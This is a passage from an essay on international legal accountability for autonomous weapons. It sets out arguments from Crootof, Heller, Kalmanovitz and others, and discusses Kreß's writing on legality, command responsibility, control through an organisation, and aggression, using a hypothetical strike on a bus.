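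Gaeta suggests another way to hold the people who develop weapons criminally responsible. If states' duty to review new weapons under Article 36 also bound the individuals involved, a serious failure to carry it out could be a crime. She presents this as a hypothesis still to be explored. It resembles Corn's idea of procurement responsibility and would also need new law.

### Why command responsibility does not fit

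Article 28, the Statute's rule on command responsibility, may seem to allow a commander to be punished despite her lack of knowledge. It requires that a military superior had effective control over the forces involved and knew or should have known of their crimes. The "should have known" standard is much lower than the one in Article 30, and a commander who never opened the test reports might well meet it.

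The argument fails at an earlier step, because command responsibility presupposes a subordinate who commits a crime, and a munition has no intent and so cannot commit one. Crootof adds that control over an autonomous weapon differs from control over soldiers, because nobody can punish the weapon and it may act too fast for a supervisor to call off an attack. She also asks what would put a commander on notice. If one munition has hit a bus, it is unclear whether that warns the commander about that munition, every munition with the same software, or only the risk to buses.

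Article 28 applies normally once a human subordinate has committed a crime, but an autonomous weapon does not count as a subordinate. If the operator recognised the bus and attacked it anyway, the commander is liable if she should have known what he was about to do and failed to prevent it. She is also liable if she found out afterwards and neither punished nor reported him.

### The book's proposals for adapting the law

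Neha Jain's 2016 book chapter, *Autonomous weapons systems: new frameworks for individual responsibility*, starts from the problem that an autonomous weapon is partly like a weapon and partly like a combatant. She concludes that no single account of responsibility covers everyone involved, and that programmers, sellers, commanders and political leaders are instead linked by overlapping chains of responsibility, some under criminal law and some under civil law.

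John Danaher, who also reviewed the book, explains in *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* (2017) that Jain distinguishes two meanings of autonomy. A strongly autonomous machine would act for its own reasons, based on its own experience. A machine with what Jain calls emergent autonomy only adapts to data from its sensors by calculating probabilities, which makes its behaviour hard to predict. The munition over the town is of the second type.

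One model for cases involving strongly autonomous machines is the law on committing crimes through another person. In Danaher's example, a woman mixes poison into the sugar and asks her ten-year-old son to put some in his father's tea. The boy is innocent, and the mother is guilty of the killing. A commander who used a robot in this way could also be guilty, but only if she intended or knew what it would do, which raises the Article 30 problem again. Where the robot exceeds its instructions, command responsibility would be the closer analogy.

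Punishing a commander for the errors of an unpredictable munition would require the law to treat recklessness or negligence as sufficient for guilt. Danaher thinks even this might not be enough. Recklessness requires that a person consciously disregarded a substantial risk, and officers may consider a risk normal that civilians would find shocking. It is also uncertain whether the commander must have foreseen harm to the particular civilians killed or only to civilians in general. Negligence avoids some of these problems because it depends on what a reasonable commander would have foreseen. But a reasonable commander always foresees some risk in using a lethal weapon, so a loose standard could make almost any accident punishable. That could discourage armies from using weapons that might save lives, which opponents of autonomous weapons would welcome.

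Liu's chapter, listed in the book's contents as *Refining responsibility*, distinguishes two types of responsibility issue that autonomous weapons raise. In *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS*, Oimann (2023) attributes part of the disagreement about whether responsibility gaps exist to people confusing them with the "problem of many hands", the difficulty of dividing blame among many contributors. If the programmer hid a defect, a tester overlooked it and the commander ignored a warning, several people may be guilty, but their guilt may be hard to prove. If all three were careful, better evidence would not identify a guilty person.

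Pablo Kalmanovitz is more confident that the law can cope. In *Judgment, liability and the risks of riskless warfare* (2016), he argues that states could develop and use autonomous weapons in ways that make it possible to hold the people who design, test and deploy them fairly responsible, and even criminally liable. He worries more about whether anyone would enforce the law. A powerful army that fights a weak opponent abroad and risks few of its own soldiers has little incentive to reduce the danger to foreign civilians. For example, it might not test a munition on enough pictures of local buses. Kalmanovitz thinks public scrutiny may ultimately be the only effective pressure, but this is a modest safeguard because armies keep so much secret.

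### Making the state pay

Crootof accepts that nobody can be punished in the hard cases, and argues that nobody should be. In her view, criminal law is for conduct that society wants to prohibit absolutely, whereas autonomous weapons are too useful to ban and will sooner or later cause a disaster. She relies on "normal accident" theory, according to which complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another will inevitably have accidents over a long enough period.

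Crootof's model is tort law, the part of civil law that compensates people for wrongful injuries. It grew in the nineteenth century, when industrial machines began to injure large numbers of strangers unintentionally. She proposes an international counterpart, "war torts", meaning serious violations of humanitarian law for which a state is responsible. She argues for strict liability, under which the state would pay without proof of fault, so the families of the bus passengers would not need to show what the commander had read about the munition.

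Crootof means war torts to supplement criminal law. A commander who knowingly attacked civilians would still face trial, which addresses the objection that compensation lets individuals escape blame. Strict liability might also help with Kalmanovitz's problem, because it would make careless testing expensive. The more serious difficulty is getting states to agree. Crootof notes that they have negotiated more than a dozen treaties on liability for cross-border environmental damage, few of which have entered into force.

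Some lawyers have doubted whether existing law would treat the attack as the state's. In a 2023 article on military artificial intelligence, Boutin argued that when nobody can intervene after launch, the link between human conduct and the unlawful result becomes too weak for the usual rules. She proposed treating the system as if it acted under the state's direction and control. Gaeta replies that attribution does not depend on causation. A state acts through its armed forces, so their attack is the state's attack, whatever happens inside the software. In support, she cites a 2010 chapter by Kreß and Luigi Condorelli on the rules of attribution, which concerns state responsibility in general. *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* (Pacholska, 2022) likewise finds that such technology raises no unique issue in this area of law.

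Gaeta's answer seems right for weapons that a state's own soldiers launch, and it prevents a government from avoiding responsibility by blaming software that nobody can explain. But the state is responsible only if the attack also breaches an obligation, and some lawyers think humanitarian law implicitly excuses honest and reasonable targeting mistakes. Gaeta argues that the ban on attacking civilians has no such exception. If she is wrong, a state could admit that the strike on the bus was its act and still owe the families nothing, unless it had accepted a stricter rule such as Crootof's.

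### Whether human mistakes leave the same gap

Kevin Jon Heller, an international criminal lawyer, denied in a 2023 article that autonomous weapons create a special accountability problem. A soldier who honestly mistakes a bus for an enemy tank commits no war crime. The same is true of a soldier whose normally reliable cruise missile malfunctions, provided he did not suspect that it might. Heller concluded that the accountability gap for autonomous weapons matters only if it is larger than the existing gap for human soldiers. He expected it to be smaller, because machines lack the fear, anger and mental biases that lead people to misidentify targets.

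Bo concedes that the gap exists but denies that anyone has to accept it. She attributes it partly to laws that mainly punish intended harm and partly to a lack of political will. She also uses Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan's account of how airstrikes go wrong, in which the analyst blames the commander for demanding an unrealistic estimate of casualties, the commander blames the intelligence, and each can believe that the fault lay elsewhere. Artificial intelligence would add people and steps to this process.

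She also disputes the comparison between soldiers and machines, because armies mostly plan to combine the two. An error may begin with whoever labelled the training images, pass through the software and end with a hurried officer. Human bias can therefore enter a machine that has no emotions. There are also no good statistics on how often soldiers misidentify targets, so there is no baseline for judging the machine. This lack of data also weakens the opposite claim, that autonomous weapons make the gap larger.

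Heller's comparison remains a fair test of proposals to ban autonomous weapons because of the accountability gap. If the only alternative to the munition is a frightened gunner who would have made the same mistake, a ban would still leave no one to punish for the passengers' deaths. Bo's reply is better as an argument for changing the law. She expects the mental element to shift towards knowledge of risk, so that courts would consider whether the danger to civilians was foreseeable. Courts could then hold the commander who ignored the test reports liable, and they would have little reason to spare a gunner who took the same risk with an ordinary shell.

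## What Kreß has written about criminal responsibility in general

Judges could let knowledge of a risk suffice only if existing law allowed it, because criminal courts may not punish anyone without a prior and clear law. Kreß has written an encyclopedia entry on that principle, as well as other work on guilt and on leaders who commit crimes through subordinates. Any application of these ideas to autonomous weapons is an inference.

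### No punishment without prior law

In *Nulla poena nullum crimen sine lege*, Kreß (2010) divides the principle of no crime or punishment without law into four rules. A law may not make conduct criminal after the event. Judges may not extend a criminal law by analogy to cases outside its wording. The law must be precise enough for people to see what it forbids. In its broadest form, the principle also requires a written law, so that neither custom nor judges can create crimes.

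Kreß considers the protection of individual liberty the most important reason for the principle of legality. People can use their freedom only if they know its limits in advance, and criminal law carries the most severe condemnation and penalties. Enlightenment philosophers added that the legislature, which represents the citizens, should decide what is criminal. A threat of punishment can also deter people only if the law defines the crime before they act.

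Kreß points out that not all of these reasons support the whole principle. Concern for liberty explains why people need advance warning, but not why the warning must come from a legislature. The argument from democracy does not easily explain why a legislature may not pass retroactive laws. It also fits international criminal law badly, since governments play the main role in developing that law and there is no international legislature.

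The best-known objection to the principle of legality, which bars retroactive criminal law, comes from the Nuremberg judgment. The judges held that men who attacked neighbouring states in defiance of treaties must have known they were doing wrong, and that it would be unjust to leave them unpunished. At the Tokyo trial Justice Pal dissented, because he thought retroactive criminal law inadmissible and found no crime of aggression in the law of the time. Kreß replies that the Nuremberg judges were arguably right that the principle did not yet belong to international law in 1945, but that it has since become a human right and part of customary law, the unwritten law that grows out of the practice of states. He thinks it unlikely that a future international court would openly put justice above legality again.

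He returned to this dispute in his Nuremberg address of October 2026. Hermann Jahrreiß, a professor from Kreß's university, had raised the objection for the defence, and the British prosecutor Hartley Shawcross replied that if the charge was an innovation, the prosecution was prepared to defend it. Kreß traces the warnings the German leaders had received. The Treaty of Versailles called aggression only an offence against international morality. The Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928 banned aggressive war without making it a crime, but a Pan-American conference declared it an international crime that same year. This account of Nuremberg deals with decisions to go to war and does not mention weapons technology.

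The Rome Statute comes close to the broad form of the principle. It defines the crimes in writing, forbids analogy to the detriment of the accused and resolves ambiguity in the accused's favour. Kreß warns that the last rule does not require judges to adopt the milder interpretation whenever two are possible. It applies only if the usual methods of interpretation leave a reasonable doubt about what the law means.

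Human rights law gives judges more room to develop a crime from case to case, as long as the result fits the essence of the offence and the offender could reasonably have foreseen it. The European Court of Human Rights accepted this in two cases from the United Kingdom, where judges had abolished the rule that protected husbands from prosecution for raping their wives. In 1995 the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia went further and found that customary law already recognised war crimes in civil wars. Kreß calls that decision a "creative precedent" and says it is open to criticism under a strict ban on retroactive law.

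He also says that the principle covers the general rules on forms of liability as well as the definitions of crimes. It would follow that judges could not treat the munition that hit the bus as a subordinate in order to convict the commander under command responsibility. They could count grave risk-taking as an intentional attack only if the wording of the Statute allowed it. Otherwise states would have to amend the Statute, and the amendment would apply only to later attacks. No text was found in which Kreß draws either conclusion.

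Kreß writes in the entry that the world may one day face "atrocities of a new kind", and he is unsure whether judges would then refrain from setting creative precedents. He names no technology, though the remark might seem to anticipate the problem of autonomous weapons. He is predicting what judges might do, not recommending it.

His comments on terrorism show more of his own attitude. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many observers assumed that such acts already fell within the Court's jurisdiction, and most scholars thought they could be crimes against humanity. Kreß (2009), in *International Criminal Law*, doubted that the existing definition covered private groups that control no territory. He ended that entry by arguing that international criminal law did not urgently need to be extended further, and that states should first consolidate the new Court. This suggests that he would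 be cautious about stretching existing crimes to cover autonomous weapons, but he wrote it before such weapons were in wide use and had other problems in mind.

The rule against analogy also matters for the German offence of using prohibited weapons, in section 12 of the Code of Crimes under International Law. The section covers particular means of warfare, such as poison, chemical and biological weapons, and bullets that expand in the body. No passage about autonomous weapons has been found in Kreß's commentary on the section, but a commentary on a closed list of weapons need not discuss one that is not on it. An autonomous drone that released poison gas would fall under section 12 because of the gas, regardless of how it chose its targets, though this is an inference and not a statement by Kreß.

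### Guilt before deterrence

The Rome Statute was the first international treaty to set out general principles of criminal law in any detail. Kreß thinks its drafters put individual guilt ahead of preventing future crimes where the two conflict. His main evidence is the case of Dražen Erdemović, a soldier who told the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia that he had taken part in killings under threat of death. Judges McDonald and Vohrah rejected duress as a defence to killing, partly because they wanted the law to influence soldiers' behaviour more strongly. The Statute later allowed the defence without an exception for killing. It also excuses some mistakes about the law, including, within narrow limits, those made by people obeying orders.

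Kreß has explained how the Nuremberg judges hoped punishment would make the basic rules more effective. Deterrence can be a good reason to have a criminal court without being a reason to convict a particular person who is not to blame. This answers the objection that a court that excuses too many people will not deter anyone.

On this reasoning, a commander who had good grounds to trust her munition would deserve an acquittal even if convicting her would make other commanders more careful. This is an inference from Kreß's account of the Statute, and he does not appear to discuss such a commander. The inference does not settle how much she may trust a system before she is to blame, which is the harder question in practice.

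Kreß regards the Statute's general principles as unfinished. He compares parts of them to raw material that judges will have to refine by studying national laws. One of his examples is that the Statute does not properly distinguish between several forms of command responsibility. Kai Ambos, a criminal lawyer in Göttingen, points out in *Command responsibility and Organisationsherrschaft* that the rule holds a superior responsible both for poor supervision and for the crimes her subordinates committed. German law, by contrast, treats a superior who fails to prevent a crime as a perpetrator, but imposes a lesser form of liability for failing to supervise subordinates properly or to report their crimes.

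A lesser offence of this kind might suit the commander who ignored the test reports better than a charge of intentionally attacking civilians. Kreß does not appear to have drawn this inference, however. The German offences concern the supervision of people, so a legislature would have to extend them to weapons.

### Leaders who act through an organisation

In 1963 the German criminal lawyer Claus Roxin published a theory he had developed while studying the trial of Adolf Eichmann, an organiser of the Holocaust. Eichmann worked from a desk, and the men who carried out the killings were fully responsible for what they did. The older idea of committing a crime through another person did not fit his case, because it covered people who use someone innocent or coerced. Roxin argued that a leader can also control a crime through an organisation. If one subordinate refuses, another takes his place,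 so the leader can rely on someone carrying out the order.

The International Criminal Court first adopted the theory in detail in September 2008, in the case of the Congolese militia leaders Germain Katanga and Mathieu Ngudjolo Chui. *La co-autoría mediata* (Werle and Burghardt, 2011) describes the conditions the judges set. The organisation must have a hierarchy in which subordinates obey orders, and be large enough to replace anyone who refuses. The leader must have the mental element of the crime and know the facts that give him control.

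Each of the two men commanded only his own militia, but the prosecution alleged that they had jointly planned an attack on the village of Bogoro. The judges therefore combined control through an organisation with joint commission, so that each leader could be held responsible for what the other's men did. Werle and Burghardt approve of this, provided the two forces act together. If the leaders had merely agreed that each would attack a different village, neither would be a perpetrator of the other's attack.

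Kreß published an article on Roxin's theory in 2006. Werle and Burghardt cite it for the findings that international courts had not used commission through another person before the Rome Statute, and that no general judicial practice supported Roxin's extension to organisations. If Kreß was right, judges cannot just assume that the theory is established law worldwide. Werle and Burghardt make the same criticism of the 2008 decision, which relied mainly on German and Spanish-language scholarship and a few national judgments. They think the judges should have relied on the structure and purpose of the Statute instead. Kreß's findings about court practice don't show whether he agreed with the theory.

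Critics object that a person who freely decides to kill cannot be someone else's tool. One reply is that the Statute expressly recognises that a person can commit a crime through someone who is also criminally responsible. Ambos objects on more practical grounds that if an East German border guard had refused to shoot, the refugee would have been over the wall before a replacement arrived, and that specialists may be impossible to replace at all. He concludes that replaceability cannot support the theory on its own, and turns to Uwe Murmann's explanation, which is based on the state's duty to protect its citizens. On this view, a state that orders one citizen to injure another violates that duty, which makes the crime its own. The argument works less well for an army that attacks foreigners.

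A drone is not "another person", even though a swarm of drones seems to meet the condition of replaceability better than any army, because no drone will refuse an order and the next one is ready for launch. The theory would be useful if a general ordered a large unit to send munitions against civilians and could replace any operator who refused. This comparison rests on the Court's version of the theory, and no source was found in which Kreß makes it.

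### Whether some participants count as more guilty

Lawyers also disagree about how Article 25 treats the people involved in a crime. Under a unitary model, everyone who contributes counts as a perpetrator, and judges consider the differences between them when setting sentences. Under a differentiated model, the form of participation itself indicates how serious a person's guilt is. Werle and Burghardt report that in 1999 Kreß read the article as adopting the unitary model.

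They defend the differentiated model themselves. They put perpetrators at the top, followed by people who order or encourage a crime, then people who assist, and finally people who contribute to a group's crime in some other way. Their main reason is that international criminal law has only four crimes, each extremely serious, but often involves large numbers of people, so the name of the crime reveals little about what an individual did. They cite Kreß's 2006 article for a similar idea about using forms of participation to measure responsibility, which may mean he had moved away from his earlier reading. But the change may be smaller than it looks, because a supporter of the unitary model can also want judges to grade responsibility when sentencing.

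One drawback of ranking the forms is that someone who orders a massacre is not obviously less guilty than the soldier who carries it out. In December 2012, *Concurring Opinion of Judge Christine Van den Wyngaert* disputed both the ranking and the Court's use of Roxin's theory. Werle and Burghardt would reply that a person who could control how a crime was carried out always bears more responsibility than someone who could not. A leader with enough power over the soldier would then be a perpetrator too.

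If a programmer knowingly helped a commander attack civilians with an autonomous weapon, the choice of model would mainly affect how a court describes the programmer. He would be a perpetrator under the unitary model and probably an assistant under the differentiated one. Neither model would make him guilty if he knew nothing of the plan. Kreß is not known to have drawn these inferences from either of his texts.

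### Why aggression is a crime of leaders

Aggression is the only international crime limited to leaders, meaning people in a position to control or direct the political or military action of a state. The limit follows from the nature of the crime, which depends on a state's use of armed force. Ordinary soldiers take part in the war but don't decide whether their country starts it. In the Nuremberg address, Kreß quotes the American prosecutor Robert Jackson, who saw making "statesmen responsible to law" as the ultimate step in avoiding recurrent wars.

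Kreß does not want to extend this limit to the other crimes. The legal scholar Hoyer had proposed doing so because a subordinate may face punishment by his own state if he disobeys and by an international court if he obeys. Kreß accepts that this conflict can be real, but thinks a general exemption for lower ranks goes too far. He would have judges look at each case and reduce the sentence, or even excuse the accused, where the conflict is genuine.

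If a president began an illegal war by sending autonomous drones across a border, the drones' ability to select targets would be no defence to a charge of aggression, because the president decided to attack. The operator who launched them would not be guilty of aggression but could still be guilty of war crimes. If a drone crossed the border because of a software fault, a charge of aggression would probably fail, because no leader would have decided to attack. No discussion of these cases by Kreß has been found, although they fall within his main field.

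### Companies and states

Kreß says that no legal person bears criminal responsibility under present international law, so only human beings can be punished, not companies or states. He links this to the Nuremberg judges' view that men, not abstract entities, commit these crimes. The obvious objection is that such crimes usually depend on a state's leadership and resources, so convicting a few people may leave the larger organisation untouched, though state responsibility partly answers this.

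The 2010 chapter by Kreß and Condorelli covers the general rules on which acts count as a state's own. Gaeta applies those rules to autonomous weapons, but no text was found in which Kreß does so. His statement about legal persons implies that the company that built the munition could not stand trial at the International Criminal Court for the deaths on the bus, though its managers could if they met the conditions for individual guilt. No text was found in which he draws this conclusion either.
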